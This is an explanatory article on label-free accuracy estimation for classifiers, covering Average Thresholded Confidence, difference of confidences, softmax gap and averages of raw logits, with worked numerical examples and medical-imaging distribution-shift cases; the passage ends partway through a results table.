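# Average Thresholded Confidence and averages of logits: estimating a classifier's accuracy without labels

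## The problem of measuring accuracy without labels

Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC) estimates a trained classifier's accuracy on new data that nobody has labelled. A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. For example, it might sort tissue samples into healthy and cancerous. A label is the correct class for an input, and accuracy is the share of inputs the classifier gets right. Without labels, nobody can count the correct predictions, so accuracy has to be estimated from indirect evidence. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proposed ATC in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. ATC uses the probability that the classifier assigns to each of its predictions. Simpler measures average those probabilities, or the raw scores behind them, called logits.

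### A tumour classifier at a new hospital

One task in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for studying how models perform under changed conditions, is to detect breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. The classifier has to tell whether a small square patch from a microscope image of lymph-node tissue contains tumour. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) describes a training set of 302,436 patches from 30 slides at three hospitals and two test sets: 33,560 other patches from the same slides, and 85,054 patches from ten slides at a different hospital. Half the patches in every set contain tumour, so random guessing would score 50%. A standard neural network scored 93.2% on patches from the three original hospitals and 70.3% on patches from the new one.

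Laboratories differ in their staining, scanners and patients, and earlier work on similar slides suggests that staining is the main source of variation. The 93.2% accuracy was measured correctly, but it holds only for inputs like those it was measured on. Someone who relied on that figure when installing the classifier at the new hospital would have expected about one mistake in fifteen and got nearly one in three.

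An old performance figure can also mislead when a model relies on where its images came from. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays pooled from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. The AUC was 0.931 on new images from those two institutions and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones, and a network could tell the two institutions' images apart more than 99.9% of the time. Sorting patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Part of the 0.931 probably came from recognising the hospital, which would not help on the Indiana images.

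A classifier does not always perform worse on data from a new source. Zech and colleagues compared performance on old and new data five times and found a significant drop in three. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 review, covers six models, all of which did worse on independent data, most of them only slightly. *NeuroPlast*, a 2026 paper on medical images, reports larger drops, from 97.9% to 79.5% for a chest X-ray model moved from Guangzhou to images from Qatar and Bangladesh, and from 81.7% to 65.2% for a skin-cancer model moved from Vienna to Barcelona. The loss can be close to zero or more than twenty points, and its size can't be predicted from the accuracy on the original data.

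### Why not label the new data?

The direct way to measure accuracy at the new hospital is to label a random sample of its patches. With 100 labelled patches, an accuracy estimate near 70% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Narrowing the margin to 2 points takes about 2,000 patches, and more if many come from the same slide, since neighbouring patches resemble one another.

Each of those labels depends on an expert. *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients* (Litjens, Bandi and colleagues, 2018) describes the collection the slides come from, which the team assembled at five Dutch medical centres. One image has about 10 gigapixels, and a tumour deposit can be as small as a single cell. In the larger part of the collection, which has 1,000 slides, a pathologist checked one label per slide. Patch labels require someone to outline every tumour,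 and the team did this for only 50 of those 1,000 slides. When the ordinary stain left doubt, they consulted a second section with a different stain. They still had to correct the labels of 3 of the 1,399 slides after a comparison with the best algorithms.

Reading times give a rough idea of the effort labelling takes. The Daily Star's *Artificial intelligence (AI) could help detect lymph node metastases* summarises a study in which one pathologist, working without a time limit, took 30 hours to read 129 slides, or about 14 minutes each. Six pathologists in *Deep neural network trained on gigapixel images improves lymph node metastasis detection* took a median of 161 seconds per slide. Neither figure includes drawing outlines. Expert annotation remains scarce. *Pixel-level annotations of context region for trustworthy diagnosis* (Dutta, Sekh and colleagues, 2025) provides detailed markings,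 which doctors drew and a pathologist verified, for 73 slides.

Labelling takes money and time, and the labels may still not represent the data a classifier meets later. *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (Deng and Zheng, 2021), an early statement of the problem, gives the example of licence-plate recognition, where labelling every car on hand would not cover future lighting and weather. Garg and colleagues point out that if the new data keep changing, the labelling has to be repeated each time.

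Researchers therefore ask what they can learn from the inputs alone. The source data are the labelled data used to train and validate a model, and the target data are the new, unlabelled data. A distribution shift is a difference between the distributions that the two come from. In the set-up that Garg and colleagues use, the aim is to estimate a finished model's accuracy on a set of target inputs, without altering the model, using those inputs and some labelled source data held back from training. The classes stay the same, but the inputs or their relation to the classes may change. Garg and colleagues also proved that no method can succeed under every kind of shift, so each one relies on some assumption about what has changed.

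### From logits to confidence

For each input, a neural-network classifier computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

softmax(z)ⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₗ exp(zₗ)

Suppose a classifier gives three classes logits of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11, so the softmax probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The maximum confidence for this input is the largest probability, 0.67. Logits of 7, 6 and 5 give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Raising the largest logit from 2 to 7 in this way would therefore change an average of raw logits but not an average of probabilities.

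A classifier is calibrated if, at every level of confidence, its confidence equals its chance of being right. Of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, for example, 80 should be correct. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that the large networks of the time were poorly calibrated, usually because they were too confident. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy was 16.5 percentage points.

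Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all logits by a single number T, fitted on held-out labelled source data. With T = 2, the logits 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities flatten to about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The order of the classes stays the same, so the predictions and the accuracy don't change. On the 110-layer network, temperature scaling cut the gap from 16.5 points to 1.3.

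If a model were calibrated on the target data, its average confidence would equal its accuracy, and we could estimate accuracy without labels. Suppose it made 100 predictions at confidence 0.8 and 100 at 0.6. It would get 80 and 60 of them right, so its accuracy would be 140 out of 200, or 70%, the same as its average confidence. But Guo and colleagues fitted and tested their temperatures on data from one distribution. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large comparison in which calibration and accuracy both got worse under distribution shift, so average confidence becomes unreliable when we need it to estimate accuracy.

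Confidence is still informative under distribution shift, but the same confidence score can correspond to a different chance of being correct. Deng and Zheng tried a simple rule that counted a prediction as correct whenever its maximum confidence exceeded 0.7. For a classifier of everyday photographs, the rule estimated accuracy on two outside collections at 88.3% and 93.3%, against true values of 86.1% and 93.4%. For a classifier trained on handwritten digits, it estimated 43.6% on another set of digits, where the true accuracy was 64.1%, and 10.1% on house numbers, where it was 25.5%. ATC also counts predictions above a threshold, but sets the threshold for each model from its source data.

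### Estimating one model's accuracy and ranking many

A hospital may want to know whether the classifier it owns is good enough to use, or which of ten classifiers on offer is best. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes estimating a fixed model's accuracy on many datasets from ranking many models on one dataset, as does *What Does Softmax Probability Tell Us about Classifiers Ranking* (Tu, Deng and colleagues, 2024). Papers often use the same scores for both tasks, but a score that estimates accuracy well may rank models poorly, as two hypothetical estimators show.

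| | True accuracy | Estimator A, always 10 points too high | Estimator B, off by 2 points either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 70% | 80% | 72% |
| Model Y | 71% | 81% | 69% |

Estimator A orders the two models correctly, and would order a thousand correctly, but it is useless for deciding whether model X is safe to install. Estimator B's estimates are close to the true accuracies, but they put the two models in the wrong order, and could do so for any pair whose true accuracies differ by less than 4 points. How much these errors matter depends on the purpose. Choosing X over Y loses one point of accuracy, whereas trusting A's estimate of 80% could put a model into service that nobody would have accepted had they known its accuracy was 70%.

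Real scores can likewise track one network's accuracy across datasets but fail to rank different networks. Deng and colleagues tested average energy, a mean over the dataset of a number computed from raw logits. For a single network, DenseNet, it followed accuracy closely across corrupted versions of a photograph collection, with an R² of 0.976, where 1 is a perfect fit. When they used it to rank a large pool of different models on one re-collected test set, the rank correlation was −0.230, where 1 would be a perfect order and 0 no relation. A likely reason is that logits of different models lie in very different ranges, which is how Tu and colleagues explain the failure of their own logit-based score. Within one network, the scale of the logits is the same on every dataset, so a fall in their average can reflect harder inputs. Between networks, it may reflect only a constant offset, like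 that between logits of 2, 1, 0 and 7, 6, 5, which give the same softmax probabilities.

Model ranking, unlike accuracy estimation, has a simple baseline that uses no target data. Target accuracy often rises with source accuracy, so one can rank models by their accuracy on labelled source data. This method is called accuracy-on-the-line (AoL), and a label-free score is useful for ranking only where it does better. Even near-identical models usually differ in target accuracy. In the tumour task, repeated runs of the same training recipe gave accuracies at the new hospital with a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

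### How researchers score the estimators

Four measures recur.

- Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy.
- R² runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely a straight line fits the points when one plots a score against true accuracy.
- Spearman's ρ compares the positions of the models in two orderings, and runs from −1 (reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).
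- Weighted Kendall's τ checks pair by pair whether two orderings agree on which model is better, with more weight on the top places, and has the same range.

An estimator can have a high R² and still be inaccurate. Estimator A, wrong by 10 points every time, would have an R² of 1, because its points lie on a perfect line. Turning a score into an accuracy requires fitting a line to labelled datasets from shifted distributions. Garg and colleagues object that practitioners usually lack these datasets, and that a line fitted to one kind of shift may not suit another. MAE needs no such line, but it applies only to scores that are already on the scale of accuracy, which average energy is not.

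To compute any of the four, researchers need the truth, so they test on data that do have labels and hide the labels from the estimator. Most image experiments start from ImageNet, more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, or CIFAR-10, small pictures in ten classes. The target data then come in a few kinds:

- Artificial corruptions: software adds noise, blur and the like to existing test images, as in ImageNet-C, which applies 19 types at five strengths each.
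- Re-collected test sets: researchers gather new images in an attempt to reproduce the original test set, as in ImageNet-V2 and CIFAR-10.2.
- Sketches and renditions: the same objects appear as drawings, paintings or other artwork, as in ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R.
- New subpopulations: the classes stay the same but their members change, as if a model had learned "dog" from some breeds and then had to recognise others; the BREEDS datasets work this way.
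- Field data: real deployments supply the shift, as with the hospital slides, or with photographs of 182 animal species from camera traps that contributed nothing to the training set.

Corrupted test sets far outnumber the others, since ImageNet-C alone supplies 95. They are easy to make because they alter the same photographs and keep the original labels. An average over many test sets can therefore mostly reflect results on noise and blur, and the hospital slides may barely affect it.

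## How the confidence-based estimators are computed

All the estimators described below start from the softmax probabilities that a classifier gives for each target input. The following invented example is too small for real use, but each step is easy to check by hand. A three-class classifier is run on ten labelled source inputs not used in its training, and its maximum confidences are .99, .97, .95, .92, .90, .85, .80, .70, .60 and .50. Eight of the ten predictions are correct, so its source accuracy is 80%. On ten unlabelled target inputs, its maximum confidences are .98, .93, .88, .78, .72, .66, .62, .58, .52 and .45.

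### Average confidence and difference of confidences

Write cᵢ for the maximum confidence on target input i, and n for the number of target inputs. Average confidence (AC) is their mean.

AC = (1/n) Σᵢ cᵢ

The ten target confidences add up to 7.12, so AC estimates the target accuracy at 71.2%. It needs no labels and no source data. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) use it as a baseline in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, because a perfectly calibrated model's average confidence equals its accuracy. The example classifier is slightly overconfident even on source data, where its average confidence is 81.8% and its accuracy is 80%, and AC does not correct for this.

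Guillory and colleagues proposed difference of confidences (DoC), which corrects for miscalibration on the source data. It starts from the source accuracy and subtracts the fall in average confidence from the source data to the target data.

DoC = source accuracy − (AC on source − AC on target)

In the example, average confidence falls from 81.8% to 71.2%, a drop of 10.6 points, so DoC is 80 − 10.6 = 69.4%. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents the formula as AC with a constant correction. In the example, the classifier was overconfident by 1.8 points on source data, and DoC subtracts this from the target's average confidence of 71.2%. This assumes that overconfidence stays the same when the data change. If a shift made the classifier wrong more often but left its average confidence at 81.8%, the DoC estimate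 would still be 80%.

In the original paper, Guillory and colleagues mainly used the difference of confidences as an input to a regression, which learned from labelled shifted datasets how much accuracy drops for a given drop in confidence. They also tested it without the regression, under the name DoC-Feat. In later papers, including that of Garg and colleagues, "DoC" usually means this simpler version, which is the one defined above.

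Both measures need care when the target data contain only some of the source classes, as with ImageNet-R, which covers 200 of ImageNet's 1,000. Guillory and colleagues take the largest probability among the shared classes and compute the source average over only the source inputs from those classes. This requires knowing which classes are missing, and someone with only unlabelled images may not know this.

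### Average Thresholded Confidence

ATC estimates accuracy as the share of predictions whose confidence is above a cut-off, instead of averaging the confidence. The idea comes from work on detecting errors by Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), who showed that classifiers tend to give higher maximum confidence to inputs they get right than to inputs they get wrong or inputs unlike their training data. Deng and Zheng used this to estimate accuracy with a fixed cut-off of 0.7, but left open how to choose the cut-off for a given model. Garg and colleagues choose the cut-off whose estimate matches the model's actual accuracy on source data.

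1. Run the classifier on labelled source validation data. Record its accuracy there, and a score for each input that is high when the classifier is confident.
2. Choose a threshold t such that the share of validation inputs scoring above t equals the validation accuracy.
3. Run the classifier on the target data. The share of target inputs scoring above t is the estimated accuracy.

Let s(x) be the score of input x, and let 1[…] equal 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. With m validation inputs vⱼ and n target inputs xᵢ, the threshold satisfies

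(1/m) Σⱼ 1[s(vⱼ) > t] = source accuracy

and the estimate is

ATC = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[s(xᵢ) > t]

The ATC-MC version uses maximum confidence as the score. In the example, eight of the ten source predictions are correct, so eight of the ten source confidences must lie above the threshold. The threshold is therefore between .60 and .70, say .65. Six of the ten target confidences exceed .65, so ATC-MC estimates the target accuracy at 60%, about ten points below AC and DoC.

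The choice of .65 was partly arbitrary. Any threshold between .60 and .70 fits the source data equally well, but .61 would give an estimate of 70% and .69 an estimate of 50%. With thousands of validation inputs, neighbouring scores are so close that the choice hardly matters. It can matter when the validation set is small, and *On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation* (Maaz, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) suggests repeating the calculation on random resamples of the validation data and averaging the results.

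ATC and DoC both need labelled source inputs first, then unlabelled target inputs. Each reduces the source data to a single number, the threshold of .65 for ATC and the correction of 1.8 points for DoC. A hospital that received a classifier and its threshold could compute ATC on its own images without seeing the original patients' data.

### Why the count can match the accuracy

Garg and colleagues interpret the threshold by treating every prediction above it as correct and every prediction below it as wrong. This misjudges some predictions. In the example, suppose the classifier's two errors on source data are the inputs with confidences .85 and .50. With the threshold at .65, the .85 input is wrongly counted as correct, and the .60 input, which the classifier got right, is counted as wrong. The two mistakes cancel, so the number of predictions counted as correct is exactly eight.

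The same bookkeeping gives the error of ATC on any dataset:

ATC − true accuracy = share of inputs that are wrong but above t − share that are right but below t

ATC can therefore be accurate even when confidence separates right from wrong predictions rather poorly, provided the target data contain about as many wrong predictions above the threshold as correct ones below it. Suppose the classifier is wrong on two of the six target inputs above .65 and right on one of the four below it. The true accuracy is then 50%, so ATC's estimate of 60% is ten points too high. A shift that produces many confident mistakes causes this kind of overestimate.

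### Estimators that use the other probabilities

AC, DoC and ATC-MC use only the largest probability for each input. The softmax gap, which Tu and colleagues tested as a way to rank models, also uses the second largest. It is the average of the difference pᵢ⁽¹⁾ − pᵢ⁽²⁾ between the two over the target inputs.

Softmax gap = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ⁽¹⁾ − pᵢ⁽²⁾)

A small gap means the classifier gives two classes nearly equal scores. ATC-NE, the second version of ATC that Garg and colleagues tested, uses all the probabilities. Its score is negative entropy, the sum of p log p over the classes. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally probable, so negating it gives confident predictions high scores.

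To compute either measure, the example needs the rest of each target input's probabilities. Suppose they are as follows.

| Target input | Largest | Second | Third | Gap | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .98 | .01 | .01 | .97 | 0.11 |
| 2 | .93 | .05 | .02 | .88 | 0.30 |
| 3 | .88 | .08 | .04 | .80 | 0.44 |
| 4 | .78 | .15 | .07 | .63 | 0.66 |
| 5 | .72 | .20 | .08 | .52 | 0.76 |
| 6 | .66 | .24 | .10 | .42 | 0.85 |
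| 7 | .62 | .36 | .02 | .26 | 0.74 |
| 8 | .58 | .32 | .10 | .26 | 0.91 |
| 9 | .52 | .36 | .12 | .16 | 0.96 |
| 10 | .45 | .35 | .20 | .10 | 1.05 |

The gaps average 0.50. This average is useful for comparing models or datasets, and like AC it needs only target inputs. It is not on the same scale as accuracy, so 0.50 does not mean an estimated accuracy of 50%. With two classes, the second probability is one minus the first, so the average gap is always 2 × AC − 1 and adds no information to AC. The tumour classifier has two classes, so the softmax gap and AC would rank any set of models for that task identically.

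ATC-NE also needs entropies for the source inputs. Suppose the three least confident source inputs have class probabilities of (.70, .20, .10), (.60, .25, .15) and (.50, .30, .20). Their entropies are 0.80, 0.94 and 1.03, and the other seven source inputs all have lower ones. Eight source inputs must have entropies below the cut-off, so it lies between 0.80 and 0.94, say at 0.87. Seven target inputs have entropies below 0.87, so ATC-NE estimates an accuracy of 70%, compared with 60% from ATC-MC.

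The difference comes from input 7. Its maximum confidence of .62 is below the ATC-MC threshold, but the classifier gives the third class almost no probability, so the prediction has lower entropy than the one for input 6, whose maximum confidence is .66. Whether such a prediction is more likely to be correct than one that spreads its probability over all three classes depends on the classifier and the data. Without labels, nobody can tell whether 60% or 70% is closer to the true accuracy.

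### Only the order of the scores matters

ATC uses scores only by comparing them with a threshold. Squaring every confidence, on both source and target data, moves the threshold from .65 to about .42, but the same six target inputs stay above it, so the estimate is still 60%. The same change lowers AC from 71.2% to 53.6% and DoC from 69.4% to 64.1%.

Maaz and colleagues prove in general that two score functions give the same ATC estimate if they rank all possible probability vectors in the same order. The threshold then falls at the same validation input, and the same target inputs lie beyond it.

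ATC can therefore work with a badly calibrated model, as long as the same distortion affects source and target. AC works poorly for a network whose confidences all lie between .97 and 1.00, but ATC uses only their order. Each model also gets its own threshold, so a generally more confident model doesn't get a higher estimate for that reason alone, as it can with averages of raw logits.

When the data have not shifted, ATC returns the source accuracy. On the validation data themselves this is true by construction. On new data from the same distribution it holds up to sampling error, and Garg and colleagues give a bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected estimate differs from the true accuracy by no more than

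2 √( ln(4/δ) / 2m )

where m is the number of validation inputs. For 10,000 validation inputs and δ = 0.05 this comes to about 3 percentage points, and for 1,000 inputs to about 9. The bound covers the worst case, so typical errors should be smaller.

DoC also returns the source accuracy when there is no shift, because the average confidence does not fall and nothing is subtracted. AC can be wrong even without a shift: it gives 81.8% on the example's source data, and it would be off by many points for the strongly overconfident networks that Guo and colleagues studied.

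### Why temperature scaling can change ATC

Since temperature scaling never changes the predicted classes, one might expect it to leave the order of the confidences alone as well, and with two classes it does. If the larger logit exceeds the smaller by d, the maximum confidence at temperature T is

c = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T))

For any T, a larger d gives a larger c. Changing T therefore changes the confidences but not their order, so ATC stays the same. Garg and colleagues' only two-class task was recognising toxic online comments, and they report the same ATC error for it with and without temperature scaling.

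With more classes, each input has several margins, one for every class that trails the leading one, and the maximum confidence is

c = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ/T))

where dⱼ is the distance by which class j trails. T now changes how much the different margins count. At a very low temperature only the closest rival matters, because the terms for the others shrink towards zero much faster. At a very high temperature all the margins count about equally. An input with one close rival and several distant ones can therefore rank above another input at one temperature and below it at a different one.

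*Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025), a paper on networks that can stop computing early when an input is easy, gives an example with three images and four classes. At T = 1, the images have these probabilities.

| | Probabilities at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 0.3 | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | .45, .40, .10, .05 | .594 | .450 | .328 |
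| Image B | .40, .20, .20, .20 | .771 | .400 | .296 |
| Image C | .38, .30, .26, .06 | .575 | .380 | .299 |

From most to least confident, the order is B, A, C at the lowest temperature, A, B, C at T = 1, and A, C, B at the highest. Image B ranks first at low temperature because no competing class is close to its top class, and last at high temperature because it has three competing classes. Suppose image B is the source input whose confidence sets the threshold, and image C is a target input. At T = 1, image C falls below the threshold and ATC does not count it, but at T = 3 it is above the threshold and ATC counts it.

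The practical effect of this is less clear. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) studies classifiers that decline to answer when their confidence is low. Their performance also depends on the order of the scores, and the paper reports that calibration by rescaling seldom changes this order much and does little to improve it. Garg and colleagues, however, found that temperature scaling lowered ATC's error on most of their datasets, on some by more than half. The two findings are compatible because a modest change in order around the threshold can be enough to change ATC's count. Garg and colleagues left explaining the improvement to future work.

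### Choosing a score

Maximum confidence and negative entropy are only two of the possible scores for ATC. Maaz and colleagues compared six:

- maximum confidence;
- negative entropy;
- the length of the probability vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries;
- three measures of distance from the uniform vector, in which every class has the same probability: the sum of the absolute differences, the straight-line distance, and the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

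With two classes, all six scores give the same ATC estimate because each depends only on the larger probability, a, and increases as a goes from 0.5 to 1. The other probability is 1 − a, so the sum of squares, for example, is 2a² − 2a + 1, and the sum of absolute differences from the uniform vector is 2a − 1.

This no longer holds with three classes. The vectors (.5, .2, .3) and (.5, .5, 0) have the same maximum confidence, but their sums of squares are .38 and .50. The only pair of the six that Maaz and colleagues proved to agree for any number of classes is the vector's length and its straight-line distance from the uniform vector, whose squares differ by a constant.

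Theory could not establish which score was best, so the researchers ran experiments on three collections of short texts, each text labelled with one class: tweets with 6 emotions, tweets with 20 emojis, and banking queries with 77 purposes. For each collection they fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, on the first two classes, then the first three, and so on up to the full set. Each time, they used every score to estimate accuracy on the test data, with 1,000 random resamples of the validation set.

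With two classes, the six scores gave identical results, consistent with the proof. With more classes, the score with the lowest average error varied by collection. Jensen–Shannon distance had the lowest error in 3 of the 4 comparisons on emotions, but in only 1 of 18 on emojis and 2 of 75 on banking queries. Maximum confidence had the lowest error in none of the comparisons on emotions, 7 on emojis and 39 on banking queries. The differences were mostly a few tenths of a percentage point. On the full set of six emotions, for instance, the errors ranged from 1.22 to 1.33 points, compared with 2.97 for DoC.

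Counts of wins exaggerate such small differences. On banking queries, straight-line distance won 9 comparisons and vector length won 2, although the two give the same order and their results differed only by rounding. Maaz and colleagues recommend maximum confidence, mainly because it is the fastest to compute, though they note that all the scores take little computation compared with running the model.

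Their validation and test texts also came from the same collections, so their results are weak evidence about distribution shift. Garg and colleagues compared maximum confidence with negative entropy on shifted data and found that negative entropy usually did slightly better. For averages, maximum confidence seems to work better. Guillory and colleagues found that DoC predicted accuracy less well on most natural shifts when it used the difference in average entropy instead of average maximum confidence. ATC's procedure would run with any number that varies from input to input, and as Maaz and colleagues point out, nobody has explained why that number has to measure confidence.

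Li and colleagues add two more candidate scores, Doctor and Energy, from work on detecting failures. Energy uses raw logits. Doctor is (S − 1)/S, where S is the sum of squared probabilities. Doctor rises whenever S does, so it orders examples the same way as the length of the probability vector and gives the same ATC estimate.

The number of thresholds may matter more than the choice of score. A classifier trained on unbalanced classes tends to be overconfident when it predicts a common class and underconfident when it predicts a rare one. With a single threshold, too many common-class predictions and too few rare-class predictions fall above the threshold. These errors cancel on source data, but not when rare classes become more frequent. Li and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for each predicted class, so that the share of validation predictions of that class above it equals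 the accuracy of those predictions. Across three image tasks with unbalanced classes, this reduced ATC's average error from 4.38 to 3.50 points. Each threshold needs enough validation predictions of its class, so they suggest that several rare classes share one threshold.

### Share above or share below?

Some papers give ATC as the share of target inputs *below* the threshold. This is the estimated error rate, and subtracting it from 100% gives the estimated accuracy. Garg and colleagues' equations take this form, although their abstract describes the share above. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), which applies the threshold to a score that combines two models' predictions, also uses the share below and correctly calls it an error rate. Tu and colleagues give the same formula in a paper about ranking models by accuracy. Ranking models by that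 number, highest first, would put the models with the lowest estimated accuracy at the top, and a rank correlation of 0.8 would become −0.8.

Mixing the two conventions in one calculation is worse. Maaz and colleagues write that the share of source inputs below the threshold should equal a "performance metric", which works if the metric is the error rate. With the example's accuracy of 80% instead, the threshold rises to about .96, nine of the ten target inputs fall below it, and the estimate is 90%. The estimated accuracy would then rise as the model became less confident on the target data.

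Garg and colleagues make a related slip in their formulas for AC and DoC, writing "error" where the calculation requires accuracy. Taken literally, their DoC formula adds the change in average confidence to the source error rate. In the example, that gives 20 + 71.2 − 81.8 = 9.4% error, or 90.6% accuracy, even though the classifier's average confidence has fallen. With accuracy in place of error, the formula gives 69.4% again.

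## Averages of raw logits

AC, DoC and ATC first convert logits into probabilities. Other scores skip that step and average a number computed directly from the logits. Let zᵢⱼ be the logit for class j on target input i. The simplest score is the mean of the largest logit, maxⱼ zᵢⱼ, over the target inputs.

Mean largest logit = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ zᵢⱼ

Mean energy uses the logits of all the classes. For each input, it takes the negative of their log-sum-exp, which is the natural logarithm of the sum of their exponentials.

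Mean energy = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln Σⱼ exp(zᵢⱼ)

For logits of 2, 1 and 0, the largest logit is 2 and the log-sum-exp is ln 11.11 = 2.41. The energy is the negative of the log-sum-exp, −2.41, so larger logits give lower energy.

For any input, the log-sum-exp equals the largest logit minus the logarithm of the maximum confidence, here 2 − ln 0.67 = 2.41. The two scores are nearly equal when the prediction is very confident, and they never differ by more than ln K, where K is the number of classes. This limit is 1.1 for three classes and 6.9 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

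"Average of logits" loosely describes this family of scores and is not the name of a standard method. In comparison tables, such as Tu and colleagues' table of five ranking methods, AoL stands for accuracy-on-the-line, which uses no logits from the target data.

Researchers have tested mean energy more than the mean largest logit. Deng and colleagues compare twelve scores, including mean energy but not the mean largest logit, which Tu and colleagues do not report either. *Energy-Based Automated Model Evaluation* (Peng, Zou and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing the mean largest logit. Its energy formula has a temperature T, as in temperature scaling, and the energy approaches minus the largest logit as T approaches zero. With T = 0.01, a normalised version of the paper's score estimated the accuracy of a small image network with an average error of 1.72 points, compared with 1.78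 at T = 1. For that network, the largest logit seems to have been about as informative as all ten logits together.

### Why use raw logits?

One argument for logits is geometric. The last layer of a classifier receives a list of numbers h describing the input, called features, and multiplies it by a list of weights wₖ for each class k to get the logit zₖ = wₖ·h. Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *MANO*, point out that the points where this product is zero form a flat boundary, and that the distance of an input from it is

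distance = |zₖ| / ‖wₖ‖

where ‖wₖ‖ is the length of the weight list. With weights (3, 4) and features (2, 1), the logit is 10, the length is 5 and the distance is 2. For a finished model the weights are fixed, so a larger logit means a greater distance.

Distance from the decision boundary is informative about accuracy only under the low-density separation assumption, which holds that a good boundary runs through regions with few inputs and that most mistakes happen close to it. Researchers have often found that misclassified inputs lie closer to the boundary. But the assumption comes from work in which the labelled and unlabelled data have the same distribution. Xie and colleagues give the example of a network trained on Latin letters and tested on Cyrillic ones. It would confidently read the Cyrillic "В" as a Latin "B", and no function of its logits would reveal the mistake.

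The geometry also supports raw logits less than it seems to. A classifier's prediction changes from class 1 to class 2 where the two logits are equal, not where one logit crosses zero. The distance to that boundary is (z₁ − z₂)/‖w₁ − w₂‖, and softmax preserves the difference z₁ − z₂, which equals ln(p₁/p₂). In the running example, ln(0.665/0.245) ≈ 1, the gap between the logits 2 and 1.

A different argument is that softmax discards information. It removes the common level of the logits, so (2, 1, 0) and (12, 11, 10) give the same probabilities. *ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) examined whether this level is informative by plotting the logits of a network that sorts photographs of birds into two classes. The wrong predictions gathered where the common level was low for one class and where it was high for the other. Two inputs with identical probabilities could therefore have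 different chances of being right.

Liu and colleagues also argue, however, that the common level varies little. The gradient of the usual training loss with respect to the logits sums to zero. If the correct class has logit 2, for example, the gradient is (−0.33, 0.24, 0.09). Training therefore tends to keep the sum of the logits in a narrow band. For a network with 128 features and ten classes, Liu and colleagues estimate with 99.9% confidence that the band is less than 1.12 wide. Their calculation uses the size of the weights and features at the start of training, and features can grow a good deal afterwards, so the band may be wider in a finished network. If it is that narrow, softmax loses little by discarding the common level.

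Another drawback of averaging probabilities is that they cannot exceed 1. Logits of (10, 0, 0) and (20, 0, 0) both give a maximum confidence that rounds to 1.00, so they contribute almost equally to an average of confidences but differently to an average of largest logits.

### The problem of shift and scale

The information that raw logits keep also makes their averages hard to compare. The table shows the effect of adding 10 to each of the logits 2, 1 and 0, and of doubling each.

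| Logits | Largest logit | Energy | Softmax probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 2 | −2.41 | .67, .24, .09 |
| 12, 11, 10 | 12 | −12.41 | .67, .24, .09 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 4 | −4.14 | .87, .12, .02 |

Adding 10 multiplies the largest logit by six, and doubling raises the confidence from .67 to .87, but neither changes the prediction. If one model's logits were always twice another's plus 10, the two models would make the same predictions and have the same accuracy, but their average logits would be far apart.

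Ordinary training does not force two networks to produce logits with the same level or scale. Differences in either one affect averages of logits, but only differences in scale affect averages of probabilities.

ATC avoids both problems, even with raw logits, because its threshold adjusts with them. If every logit of a model is 10 higher, the threshold on the largest logit is also 10 higher, and the same target inputs exceed it. Doubling the logits likewise doubles the threshold. Energy can therefore serve as a score for ATC, as in Li and colleagues' list of candidates, though its plain average is a poor basis for comparing models. The adjustment fails if the logits change between source and target data for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

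### How well does mean energy work?

Mean energy can track one model's accuracy across datasets. Peng and colleagues show that as more fog is added to photographs, a network's accuracy falls and its mean energy rises. On corrupted versions of ImageNet, mean energy had an average R² of 0.953 over three networks, compared with 0.892 for ATC. Both did worse on MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with 0.595 for mean energy and 0.459 for ATC.

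Deng and colleagues got a less favourable result with a wider range of networks. They report an overall average R² of 0.795 for mean energy and 0.891 for ATC. The averages they give for the four collections of test sets, shown below, have slightly lower means, 0.770 and 0.877, but the gap is about the same.

| Test sets | Networks | Mean energy, R² | ATC, R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 3 | .884 | .902 |
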